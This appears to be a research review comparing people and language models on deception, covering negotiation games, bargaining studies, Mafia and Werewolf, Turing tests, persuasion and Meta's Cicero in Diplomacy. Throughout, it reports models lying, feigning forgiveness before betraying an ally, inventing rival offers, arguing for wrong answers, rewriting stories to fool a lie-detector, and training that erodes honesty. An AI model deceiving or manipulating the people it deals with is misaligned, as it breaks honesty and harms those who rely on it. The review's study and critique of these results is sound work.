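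A player starts each turn with two new troops, plus two for each region they fully control. They can then attack neighbors, with dice deciding the outcome, and open one private conversation of up to eight messages. They can also place up to two extra troops on a rival's territory, which the game calls support. These troops can't go to the player's own territories or carry over to the next turn, so the only drawback of giving them away is that it strengthens a rival. Players may promise support, agree not to attack each other or plan a joint attack, but the rules don't enforce these agreements.

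O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and faculty members at Berkeley. Together they played 82 games, each against three models, without knowing which models they faced. The pool contained three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast) and three weaker ones. The researchers then replayed the 82 starting positions with a model in the human seat. In one set of replays, they drew that model at random from the pool and called these players the reference agents. In another set, they always used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

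| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support made, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Follow-through rate | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
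| Negotiations marked as deceptive | not scored | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People won almost twice as often as the reference agents and about as often as Gemini. They received more than five promises of support for each one they made, while Gemini made almost two for each one it received.

People also walked away from more negotiations, but it isn't clear how many more, because O'Neill and colleagues put the human deal rate at 83.5% in their main results and at 73.5% in their introduction and appendix. Both figures are well below the models' rates. The evidence that people made more counteroffers is strong in the comparison with Gemini and borderline in the one with the reference agents (p = 0.057).

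Some of the models' readiness to make deals may come from their instructions. The human participants received the rules without tactical advice, but the models' prompt described conversations as a way to "form alliances, propose mutually beneficial deals, or coordinate strategy", which could easily encourage a model to agree to proposals.

### Who keeps an agreement

In their abstract, O'Neill and colleagues call people "significantly less reliable partners" than the models. Their results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose follow-through rate was 12 points higher than people's (p = 0.00062). The 5-point gap between people and the reference agents could easily be chance (p = 0.43), and O'Neill and colleagues describe the two groups as similarly reliable in the results section. The tests also compare games rather than participants, and some participants played as many as six games,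 so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these p-values suggest.

People and models also promised different things, which could affect the comparison with Gemini. A player can keep a promise of support at once by placing the troops, but a promise not to attack may have to hold for several turns while the board changes. Promises of support made up nearly half of Gemini's own commitments and about a tenth of people's, assuming the two sides of a deal split the other commitments equally.

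If every player, human or machine, kept 90% of support promises and 64% of all others, the follow-through rate would be 67% for people, 72% for the reference agents and 76% for Gemini, close to the actual figures. The 90% and 64% are invented, but the example shows that the whole gap could come from what players promised, not how often they kept each kind of promise. Separate rates for each kind would show whether it does.

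The partners' identity also matters, because every promise that participants broke was made to a machine, and people may feel less guilt about exploiting machines. O'Neill and colleagues ran no games among people, so we don't know how often the same participants would have betrayed one another.

A low follow-through rate is also less of a fault here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where keeping promises was profitable. Only one player can win the war game, so a player has to stop an ally who is about to complete an objective, whatever the two agreed earlier.

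### Deception in private notes

The models wrote a short private reason for each action and message. To score deception, a judge model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation along with the private reasons of the player who had started it, and decided whether that player had lied, deliberately misled the other player or hidden its intentions in bad faith. The human participants wrote no private reasons, so O'Neill and colleagues gave them no deception score. A judge reading only their messages would have missed any plan the messages concealed, and people would have seemed more honest than the models partly for that reason.

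In one game, the notes revealed how a model playing Yellow deceived Blue. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, formed alliances with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, and won by turning on Blue. Some of this, such as the false forgiveness, is plainly deceptive. Hiding the objective is harder to judge because the rules make all objectives secret, and the judge had to decide when keeping that secret became bad faith.

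Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest follow-through rate but also a higher deception rate than the reference agents. A player can keep every agreement and still mislead a partner about why it wants them. People's lower follow-through rate therefore can't replace their missing deception score.

O'Neill and colleagues next tested whether deception helps a model win. They added a line of advice to one model's instructions in each game and ran 162 games for each kind of advice.

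| Added advice | Games won | Negotiations marked as deceptive | Follow-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| Propose deals that favor you | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask others for support | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |

The advice to deceive raised the win rate by 10.5 points (p = 0.017). It nearly quadrupled the deception rate but lowered follow-through by only 8 points, so most of the added deception can't have been broken agreements.

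Asking for support worked almost as well, with 50 wins compared with 53, and hardly changed deception or follow-through. A model could therefore do better in this game without becoming less honest. All these gains are somewhat uncertain because O'Neill and colleagues tried several kinds of advice and none of the p-values is very small. The gains also come from games against other models, which accept most deals. People reject more offers and may be harder to fool.

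The advice to propose favorable deals didn't mention deception, but the deception rate rose by 9 points. Telling a model to bargain hard may also make it somewhat more dishonest.

### Dividing the gains from a deal

In the war game, a deal is only a means to winning, so its value is hard to measure. Ordinary bargaining is easier to score. Suppose a seller could get $500,000 for a property elsewhere, and a buyer could get an equally good property elsewhere for $700,000. These are their outside options, the best each can do if the talks fail. If they agree on $580,000, the seller gains $80,000 compared with no deal, and the buyer gains $120,000. The total gain of $200,000 is called the surplus, and the seller's share is 40%.

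Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used this method to compare models with students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. In the simplest comparison, students negotiated with students, and models negotiated with copies of themselves. They negotiated a job offer with several issues, including salary, start date and location. The surplus in such a task isn't fixed. If location matters a lot to the candidate and little to the firm, the candidate can accept a lower salary in return for the preferred city, and both sides gain.

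The 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the largest possible surplus. Of the 13 models, three did significantly better: GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (95.3%) and Grok 4 (94.3%). Six did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%, and the other four did not differ significantly from the students. Zhu and colleagues had excluded models that couldn't reliably complete this negotiation, so the 13 aren't typical of all language models.

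They also tested the models with a planning aid that made them summarize the offers so far and plan their next move before each message. With this aid, none of the models did significantly worse than the students. That suggests the weaker models had trouble keeping track of the issues and finding good trades, since the aid didn't change what they stood to gain. A large surplus is therefore better evidence of skill at finding mutual gains than of willingness to help a partner.

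Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. In a task called Main Street, they sold it a small property, and only the price was negotiable. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in the 68 negotiations that Zhu and colleagues analyzed. It used the planning aid in half of them, and its lead was statistically significant with and without the aid.

But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and one role may be easier than the other. In a similar task, in which models haggled with one another over a contractor's price, Zhu and colleagues estimated that two equally skilled models would split the surplus roughly 60 to 40 because of their roles alone. An advantage of that size would account for GPT-5's entire lead, though the buyer in Main Street may not have had one.

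The students' incentives may also have mattered. They received course credit and individual feedback, and those who reached a deal, whatever the price, entered a $200 lottery. Zhu and colleagues cite a review that found that financial incentives had little effect on average bargaining behavior, and argue that training matters more.

In a second task, the students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5, which always had the planning aid. This time the researchers randomized who played recruiter and who played candidate, and the students were coached on this kind of negotiation just beforehand. In the 40 negotiations analyzed, GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus and the students took 53.8%. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.27), and the sample was too small to detect a modest advantage for either side. GPT-5 was roughly a match for trained students when they negotiated several issues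 at once. Its lead in the price-only negotiation might have been smaller if the students had also played the buyer.

### False claims about price

A negotiator who takes a larger share may be more patient or better at judging how far the other side will go, rather than more dishonest. To measure dishonesty separately, Zhu and colleagues had a judge model count materially false claims by checking them against each side's private instructions. The table gives the number of false claims per 100 messages for seven of the 13 models, without the planning aid.

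| Model | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 23 |
| o4-mini | 47 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 48 |
| Grok 4 | 21 | 7 |

Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 3 Pro lied more often when only the price was open than when several issues were. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can't trade one issue for another has to rely on claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes, which the other side can't check. The task can also change which of two models lies more. For instance, o4-mini lied about twice as often as Gemini in the price task, but Gemini lied more than seven times as often as o4-mini when several issues were open.

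These rates come from models negotiating with one another. Zhu and colleagues report the students' deals and shares of the surplus but not their lie rate, although the students' chats with GPT-5 would have allowed a comparison. So we can't tell from GPT-5's figure of 29 whether it was more or less honest than the people it bargained with.

Lying brought little advantage in the tasks with several issues. When the gap between two models' lie rates was one standard deviation wider (about 58 false claims per 100 messages), the more dishonest model took about 2 percentage points more of the surplus. The planning aid changed lie rates without a matching change in results. In the price task, when both sides used the aid, GPT-5's rate fell from 29 to 13 lies per 100 messages, while its share fell only from 63% to 60%. GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 38 to 62 with the aid, but its share fell from 52%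 to 46%.

One kind of lie does have a figure for people. Negotiators sometimes claim to have another offer that doesn't exist, which makes their outside option look better than it is. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay up to $235,000. An even split would be $230,000. If the buyer convincingly claims that a similar house is available for $229,000, the seller will think the buyer won't pay more than that. An even split would then be $227,000, so the lie saves the buyer $3,000.

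In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a house sale with these same limits to compare archived human negotiations with negotiations between copies of a model. They ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models. People invented an outside offer 3% of the time, compared with 7% for o4-mini and 5% for GPT-4.1-nano. The other two models did so less often than people.

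If these figures are shares of negotiations, o4-mini invented an offer in about four more negotiations per hundred than people did. That is a small difference to base a claim about honesty on, and some models invented offers less often than people did. Invented offers were more common when the researchers left details of the house and its neighborhood out of the models' prompts. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation for lying about price, since a negotiator with few facts to argue from may be more inclined to make some up.

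Sellers played by several of the models, including o4-mini, often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early on, against their instructions. The same model could therefore invent offers more often than people did and still reveal information it had good reason to withhold. People settled at a median price of $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, and for two of them the median was no higher than the seller's lowest acceptable price.

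People also bargained differently from the models. They most often listened and asked what the other side wanted, which accounted for 30% of their tactics and less than 5% of any model's. GPT-4.1-nano's main tactic was to open with an ambitious figure and concede gradually (50% of its tactics, compared with 18% of people's). Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small models, and GPT-5's results against the business students suggest that they do.

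### Training a model to bargain for profit

A company can train a model to negotiate better by rewarding it for profitable deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how this training affects honesty. The models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, and each side sent a message and a price in every round. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one. In some versions each side knew the other's limit, and in others it knew only the range the limit came from.

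GPT-5.2 judged how truthful each negotiator was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Scores of 3 and 4 were for openness, even when it put the negotiator at a disadvantage. Before any special training, the five models tested averaged between 1.11 (Claude Opus 4.7) and about 1.36 (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and a small Qwen model). They routinely misled each other but seldom lied outright.

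The deception didn't lead to better deals for the informed side. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the buyer took 70% of the surplus even though the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only the seller's range. All five models showed this pattern, and when the buyer was the informed side, the seller took the larger share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded toward it. Knowing the other side's limit may have made the informed model too willing to accept a price near that limit.

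They then trained an older open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and didn't depend on honesty. The researchers never told the model to deceive. They trained some versions only as buyers and others only as sellers, against an untrained partner.

Training moved prices sharply in the trained model's favor. If the seller of a bag of rice would accept $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2, training the seller raised the average price by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method, and training the buyer lowered it by about 45 cents. The more effective method for training sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money when it made a deal. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by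 up to 0.72 points for trained sellers.

Other versions learned both roles by playing against themselves. Two copies of such a model closed fewer deals with each other than two untrained copies did. When only one side knew the other's limit, the total gain fell by as much as 14% of the available surplus. A firm that used such a model against similar ones could therefore end up worse off than if it had left the model untrained.

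No people took part, so we can't use these scores to rank the models against human bargainers. The scores do show that further training can substantially change a model's honesty in bargaining, so a lie rate measured on a general-purpose model may not apply to a version that a company has trained to sell. The business students had also spent a semester learning to negotiate, but Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their honesty before and after the course.

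It is less certain that the trained models lied more. In an example from a version trained on both roles, the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, but the price offers went beyond what the other side could accept. The judge saw the messages, the offers and both sides' limits, so it may have scored some hard bargaining as dishonesty. A separate count of false statements about the limits would show how much of the drop came from lying.

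## Deception on assignment: hidden-role games, passing as human and false persuasion

Negotiators can choose whether to mislead each other, but players assigned the mafia role in a game of Mafia have to pretend to be harmless. Mafia, Werewolf and other social-deduction games therefore measure how well players deceive rather than how inclined they are to do so.

### A detector reads the transcripts

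Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, conclude that language models are better at deception than people. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten parts, two of them mafia. The players had two and a half minutes to talk during each day of the game. Each copy of the model kept deciding whether to send a message or wait, much as people do in a group chat, rather than taking turns.

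For a human comparison, Kao and colleagues started with 44 games that other researchers had recorded with paid online participants. They dropped 16 in which people hadn't voted or had technical trouble, which left 28 games with seven to 12 players each.

A judge model, GPT-4-Turbo, then read each transcript and guessed which two players were mafia. Kao and colleagues hid the roles of expelled players from the judge and had it guess again after each day of play. They took lower accuracy to mean that the mafia had deceived better. The judge found at least one of the two mafia 52.27% of the time in the model games and 58.62% of the time in the human games. It found both 8.09% of the time in the model games and 12.64% of the time in the human games.

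The table shows how often the detector found at least one. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day two | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day three | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day four | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |
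| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The mafia were slightly easier to guess by chance in the human games because those games had fewer players on average. Someone naming two players at random would find at least one mafia member 37.77% of the time in the model games and 40.29% in the human games. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points in the model games and 18.3 in the human games, so correcting for chance reduces the gap between them from 6.4 points to 3.8. For finding both mafia members, the same correction reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 4.1.

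The totals also overstate the evidence, because the 111 model transcripts come from only 35 games, and a game that lasted four days appears four times. On day two, when every game appears exactly once, the gap was 5.7 points with a standard error of about 12.6. The human mafia could plausibly be anywhere from 30 points easier to catch to 19 points harder. A study would need roughly 1,200 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a gap this size.

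According to the abstract, the result is "consistent regardless of the game days", but on day four the detector did better on the model games. That comparison is between only nine games and eight, so the reversal means very little. The late games are also unusual, since a ten-player game can reach day four only if the town has already expelled one of the mafia.

Nearly all of the gap comes from day one. From day two onward, the detector found at least one mafia member in 61.8% of the model transcripts and 64.4% of the human ones, both 24 points above chance. On day one, it did slightly worse than random guessing on the model games. The first day of those games apparently gave the detector no useful clues, though not necessarily because the models lied skillfully.

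### Long messages and guilty-sounding bystanders

GPT-4o players sent 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while human players sent 73, averaging six words. A model game therefore contained about 29,500 words, compared with about 430 in a human game. The daytime talk in a typical game lasted about eight minutes, long enough for a person to read perhaps 2,000 words. A human player in a model game couldn't have followed the conversation or picked out the liars.

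The detector's accuracy rose with each day of play, when it had more text to read, so Kao and colleagues reject the possibility that it was overwhelmed. But the rise doesn't show that the length of the messages did no harm, because accuracy would have risen anyway. The mafia's victims can't be mafia, and the transcript shows who they were. In a ten-player game, someone who crosses off the victims and guesses at random among the rest finds at least one mafia member 42% of the time on day two, 46% on day three and 52% on day four. The detector did better than that, but it also had more votes to look at each day.

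Shorter messages would have been a better check and were easy to get. Kao and colleagues adapted their players from the design in *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025). Eckhaus and colleagues told their agent to write short, informal messages and capped each one at 25 tokens, or word fragments. The larger of their two models averaged 6.6 words per message. Researchers can also correct for length afterward, as *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) does for model-written dialogue from Chinese Werewolf games.

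The detector's accuracy depends as much on how the bystanders behave as on how the mafia do. In one game it accused a bystander named Ronny because he was defensive and tried to turn suspicion on others. Kao and colleagues attribute this mistake to the mafia's success in behaving much like the bystanders. An equally good explanation is that GPT-4o sounds guilty even when it is innocent. All ten players were copies of one model, so they probably wrote alike whatever their roles, and the detector's accuracy would be low even if the mafia were not good at deception. Putting a single GPT-4o mafia player among human bystanders would distinguish between these explanations.

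These results don't show that models deceive better than people. The detector did about equally well on both sets of games, and the sample is too small to rule out a sizable advantage for either models or people. Kao and colleagues also didn't test whether human readers would miss the same mafia players, and they don't report how often the mafia won.

### People and models at the same table

Mixed games don't need the detector, because the other players decide whether a deception works. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, recruited 160 people for seven-player games with two werewolves. The other five, here called villagers, included a seer, who could check one player's role each night, and a doctor, who could protect one player from the werewolves.

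The researchers tested a plain language model and an improved agent, in which the model proposed several possible statements or moves and a small program trained on many games chose among them. Each took one seat alongside six people, and the researchers could compare its win rate with that of a person in the same seat. In a second arrangement, copies of the improved agent filled the other six seats.

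| Player in the seventh seat | Werewolf among people | Villager among people | Werewolf among agents | Villager among agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 54% | 29% | 61% | 25% |
| Improved agent | 67% | 36% | 70% | 30% |
| Person | 66% | 38% | 67% | 28% |

As a werewolf among people, the improved agent won as often as a person did. The plain model's win rate was 12 percentage points lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. Xu and colleagues also write that their agent beat people when the other six players were agents. That claim has little support, because the win rates of the agent and people as werewolves differed by 3 points, with a standard error of nearly 9.

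Some of the improved agent's advantage over the plain model did not come from lying. On the first night, when the werewolves know nothing about the other players, their best plan is to pick a victim at random. The plain model tended to pick Player 0, so a doctor who noticed could have saved the victim by protecting that player. The improved agent chose almost evenly among the players. Werewolves also win or lose as a pair, and when a single agent played with six people, its partner was a person.

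The participants knew which players were machines, so the experiment didn't test whether they could spot one. Even with that knowledge, they could still fail to work out that a machine was a werewolf.

### Spotting the machine

Eckhaus and colleagues ran 33 online games of Mafia, with 93 people in total and one AI agent in each game. Participants knew that one player was an AI but not which one, and they guessed after each game. In 21 games the agent ran on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and 59.6% of the guesses were right. In the other 12 it ran on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and only 14.86% were right, about the same as the 14.92% expected from choosing another player at random.

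That 14.86% matches 11 correct answers out of 74. With so few answers, the true rate could be as high as about 23%, still far below the smaller model's rate. After the participants learned who the agent was, they rated the larger model 4.3 out of 5 for similarity to a human and the smaller one 2.6.

To make the agent blend in, the researchers limited the length of its messages and delayed each one by about a second per word to imitate typing. They also had the software prompt the agent to speak up when it had been quieter than average and to hold back when it had been talking too much. Holding back probably helped, because the most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out. The agent's writing still differed from people's. A simple statistical classifier separated the larger model's messages from theirs almost perfectly, but the participants, who were busy looking for the mafia,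 didn't notice the differences.

The experiment has much less evidence on how well the agent hides that it is mafia than on how well it hides that it is a machine. Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as people did, whether or not it was mafia. But each game had one agent and usually two mafia among seven or eight players, so the agent would have been mafia in only about nine of the 33 games. Only about three of those would have involved the larger model. That is too few games to show whether the agent was a better or worse liar than the people it played with.

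Earlier agents were easier to catch. In *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023), an agent called Deep Wolf won 29% of its games as a werewolf, while the people it played with averaged 52%. These figures come from few games, since some people's individual averages were 0% or 100%. The students who played in *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024) all found the models easy to recognize. They said the models kept urging others to provide more information instead of analyzing the game. One model accused a player of staying silent even though that player's turn to speak had not yet come.

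In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), 13 people played 200 rounds, each as the only human among eight agents. Agents playing werewolf tended to give away their own role, so the researchers filtered their speeches to keep this from spoiling the games. People still often found the AI werewolves suspicious. Although the human players had no significant advantage overall, the werewolves won less often in these games than in games among agents alone, which is a further reason to doubt that a detector model can stand in for a human audience.

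People may not stay harder to deceive than models. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) tested how well people and models could judge which side each player was on in 51 recorded Werewolf matches. People were right 76.1% of the time, and models trained on the game did better. A model playing as a werewolf could therefore lose more games against newer opponents even if it lies as well as before.

### What else decides a win

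The outcome of a hidden-role game can also depend on things that have little to do with deception. In the video game *Among Us*, crew members try to finish tasks while hidden impostors kill them. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version with copies of Llama 3.2 in every role. The number of impostors strongly affected which side won, while the amount of talking made almost no difference.

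The impostors rarely told outright lies. They mostly equivocated, making vague or hedged statements they could later defend, and did so more when under suspicion. Equivocating didn't reliably help them win. Counting only false statements would make them look fairly honest, even though their task was to mislead the crew.

The software around a model can matter as much. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of *Among Us* inside the game Minecraft and kept the model fixed while changing what it could see. With a view of the whole map, impostors played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini won two games in five. With only a first-person view they won none, because they never killed anyone. Other changes, such as to the agent's planning or memory, also shifted the win rate. In a comparison of models, winners differed from losers most in physical camouflage, such as pretending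 to do the crew's tasks, and less in what they said.

Neither study had human players, but both show how easily a designer can change a model's win rate without changing the model. Xu and colleagues' improved agent and Eckhaus and colleagues' carefully paced one both had this kind of help, so their results show how well a model can do with it. A plain chatbot playing the same games might do worse.

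### Passing as human

In the conversational Turing test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and decides which is the person, so the model has to hide what it is. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to adopt a humanlike persona. Interrogators picked the model as the human more often than the real person, in 73% of games, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

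Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, also passed with this prompt. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was judged human in only 23% of its games, so the interrogators weren't just guessing. Neither language model passed reliably without the persona, so the result depends heavily on the instruction to pretend.

Earlier systems did worse in the tests reviewed in *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals. In an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, interrogators judged one partner at a time. Even with the best prompt, they took GPT-4 for a human in only 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In a public online game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, players recognized bots 60% of the time. The formats differ too much for these figures to show a steady trend.

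The people in the test only had to be themselves, while GPT-4.5 had to invent a life, so its 73% score doesn't show that it lies better than people. The score also partly reflects how closely each witness fit the interrogator's idea of a person, much as the behavioral Turing test rewards common choices. A matched experiment would also ask people to pass as something they aren't, such as a nurse or a native of another country, in front of the same interrogators.

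### Arguing for a wrong answer

Schoenegger and colleagues gave people and a model the same deceptive task in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Participants took an online quiz for a reward while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to succeed. Each persuader had to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong.

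Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than human persuaders did, both when it argued for correct answers, which raised their accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the Mafia transcripts because Claude and the human persuaders had the same assignment and the same kind of human audience.

Claude also had an advantage when it was telling the truth, so it may simply have been better at arguing. An analysis of the chats suggests that it expressed more conviction than people did. That could matter especially for wrong answers, if people hedge when they argue for something they know is false.

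Claude's persuasiveness wore off over repeated interactions with the same person, while the human persuaders' did not, so the gap between them might narrow over a longer acquaintance. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3 and found that persuasiveness depended on the model.

### Rewriting a story to fool a lie detector

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues reported a task at which people and a model failed in different ways. They trained a classifier that told true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. People and Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories to make a true one look invented or an invented one look true. Both had to preserve the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence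 after each one.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People adjusted their edits to the goal. When they disguised a lie, they used fewer words about thinking and added a little of the concrete detail typical of real memories. When they made a truth look false, they did the opposite. Llama changed the text more than people did, but its changes pushed the text toward truthfulness even when the task was to make a truth look false.

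Much of Llama's success with lies came from the rewriting itself. Pfründer and colleagues had it paraphrase the same stories once, with no mention of deception, and 35.4% of the lies passed as true. When the instructions asked it to disguise the lies, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. About two thirds of that success would therefore have occurred without any attempt to deceive. The researchers didn't run this control with people, so some of the human success rate of 52.7% may also be a side effect of rewriting.

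Because Llama made nearly every story look truer, it did less overall damage to the classifier's performance than people did. Given a random pair of one true and one invented story, the classifier scored the true one higher 86% of the time before any rewriting, 77% after Llama's rewriting and 59% after people's. Someone using the classifier could, in principle, offset part of Llama's effect by requiring a higher score before believing a story. That would work less well against people's edits, which did more to change the order of the scores.

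Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest may have left them without a sense of what human lies sound like, but they didn't test this. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, because it did best of three candidates. Independent raters found that people's rewrites strayed further from the original story than Llama's, so the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated ones. They also dropped 52 of Llama's sequences for being too short. These exclusions may have improved people's results somewhat.

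The attackers had to fool only one classifier, which may respond to features of the text that human readers ignore. People's edits matched what psychologists know about real lies, but people may also have used the classifier's feedback to find its particular weaknesses. Pfründer and colleagues propose repeating the task with several classifiers, and with human attackers trying to mislead human judges.

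## Diplomacy: long games among people, Cicero and general-purpose models

Unlike Mafia, Diplomacy doesn't assign anyone to deceive the rest, but players often have to turn on their allies to win. The best-known machine player is Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022. Meta described it as largely honest, but critics who read its messages called it an expert liar. Much of this disagreement comes from how the program worked.

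### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program with two main parts, a planner and a language model. The planner predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chooses Cicero's best move in response. It learned to value positions by playing against itself. A penalty kept its play close to human play, because a program that learns only from itself may adopt habits that human allies can't work with.

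The planner produces an intent, which is a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and the language model turns the intent into a message. If the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model may write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The intent combines the move Cicero currently plans to make with whichever of the other player's likely moves would help Cicero most. A proposal can therefore describe Cicero's plan accurately and still be a poor deal for the recipient.

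Cicero's language model learned from 12.9 million messages people sent in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy, and some of those messages were lies. The researchers labeled each message with the moves it implied, because labeling it with the moves its sender actually made would have taught the model to write "I'll stay out of Munich" when the plan was to attack Munich. A second model produced these labels by predicting moves from conversations. To make it predict moves as if the messages were honest, the researchers removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies from its training data. They considered a turn suspicious if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was likely to follow it (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

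Filters then removed many of the model's messages. In the league games, a set of classifiers rejected 53% as nonsense. Another filter rejected 19% because they made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, as a lie about it would. In tests on earlier games, this filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

Cicero had safeguards against misstating its plans, and a third filter helped it keep them secret. In sensitive situations, the filter compared eight possible messages and dropped the three that would prompt the worst responses for Cicero. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. Meta lists both consistency and "maximize value" among the purposes of its filtering.

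Cicero played 40 league games between August and October 2022. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The website told users that the site took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that they had played a machine until after the experiment. In earlier games without messages, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The league result therefore shows how well Cicero did among people who had no particular reason to treat it as a machine.

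### How a truthful message becomes false

Suppose Cicero is playing France and has an army in Burgundy, next to Munich. The planner decides to send the army to Belgium, so Cicero tells Germany that it will stay out of Munich. Italy then sends a message offering to support an attack on Munich. Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan when the turn ends. If Italy's offer makes the attack the better move, the army goes to Munich. The message to Germany is then false, although it matched the plan when Cicero sent it.

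Cicero might write to Germany again before the deadline. That message would be based on the new plan, but the third filter makes a frank warning unlikely.

The planner also has no separate reason to keep its word. In simplified form, it maximizes

expected score − λ × distance from human play

where λ sets how closely it has to imitate people. A broken promise counts against a plan only if it lowers the expected score or if people in the same position would rarely make that move.

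Cicero's promises about later turns are backed by even less planning. Its planner works out only the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the moves after that. Cicero can therefore promise to leave a border alone next year without having planned to do so.

What the design supports is a narrower kind of honesty, in which Cicero's statements about its own current moves usually match its current plan. Two expert players checked this in 126 positions chosen for their interest and found that 93% of messages were consistent with the plan before any filtering. (Both experts were members of the research team, but they didn't know which version of the model had written each message.)

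### What the transcripts prove

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, a critical online essay, team member Mike Lewis then implied that the program could not deliberately deceive. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) quote him as claiming that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They examined transcripts from Meta's experiment and rejected both claims.

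Park and colleagues' main example is of premeditated deception. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it was already planning the attack when it offered England protection.

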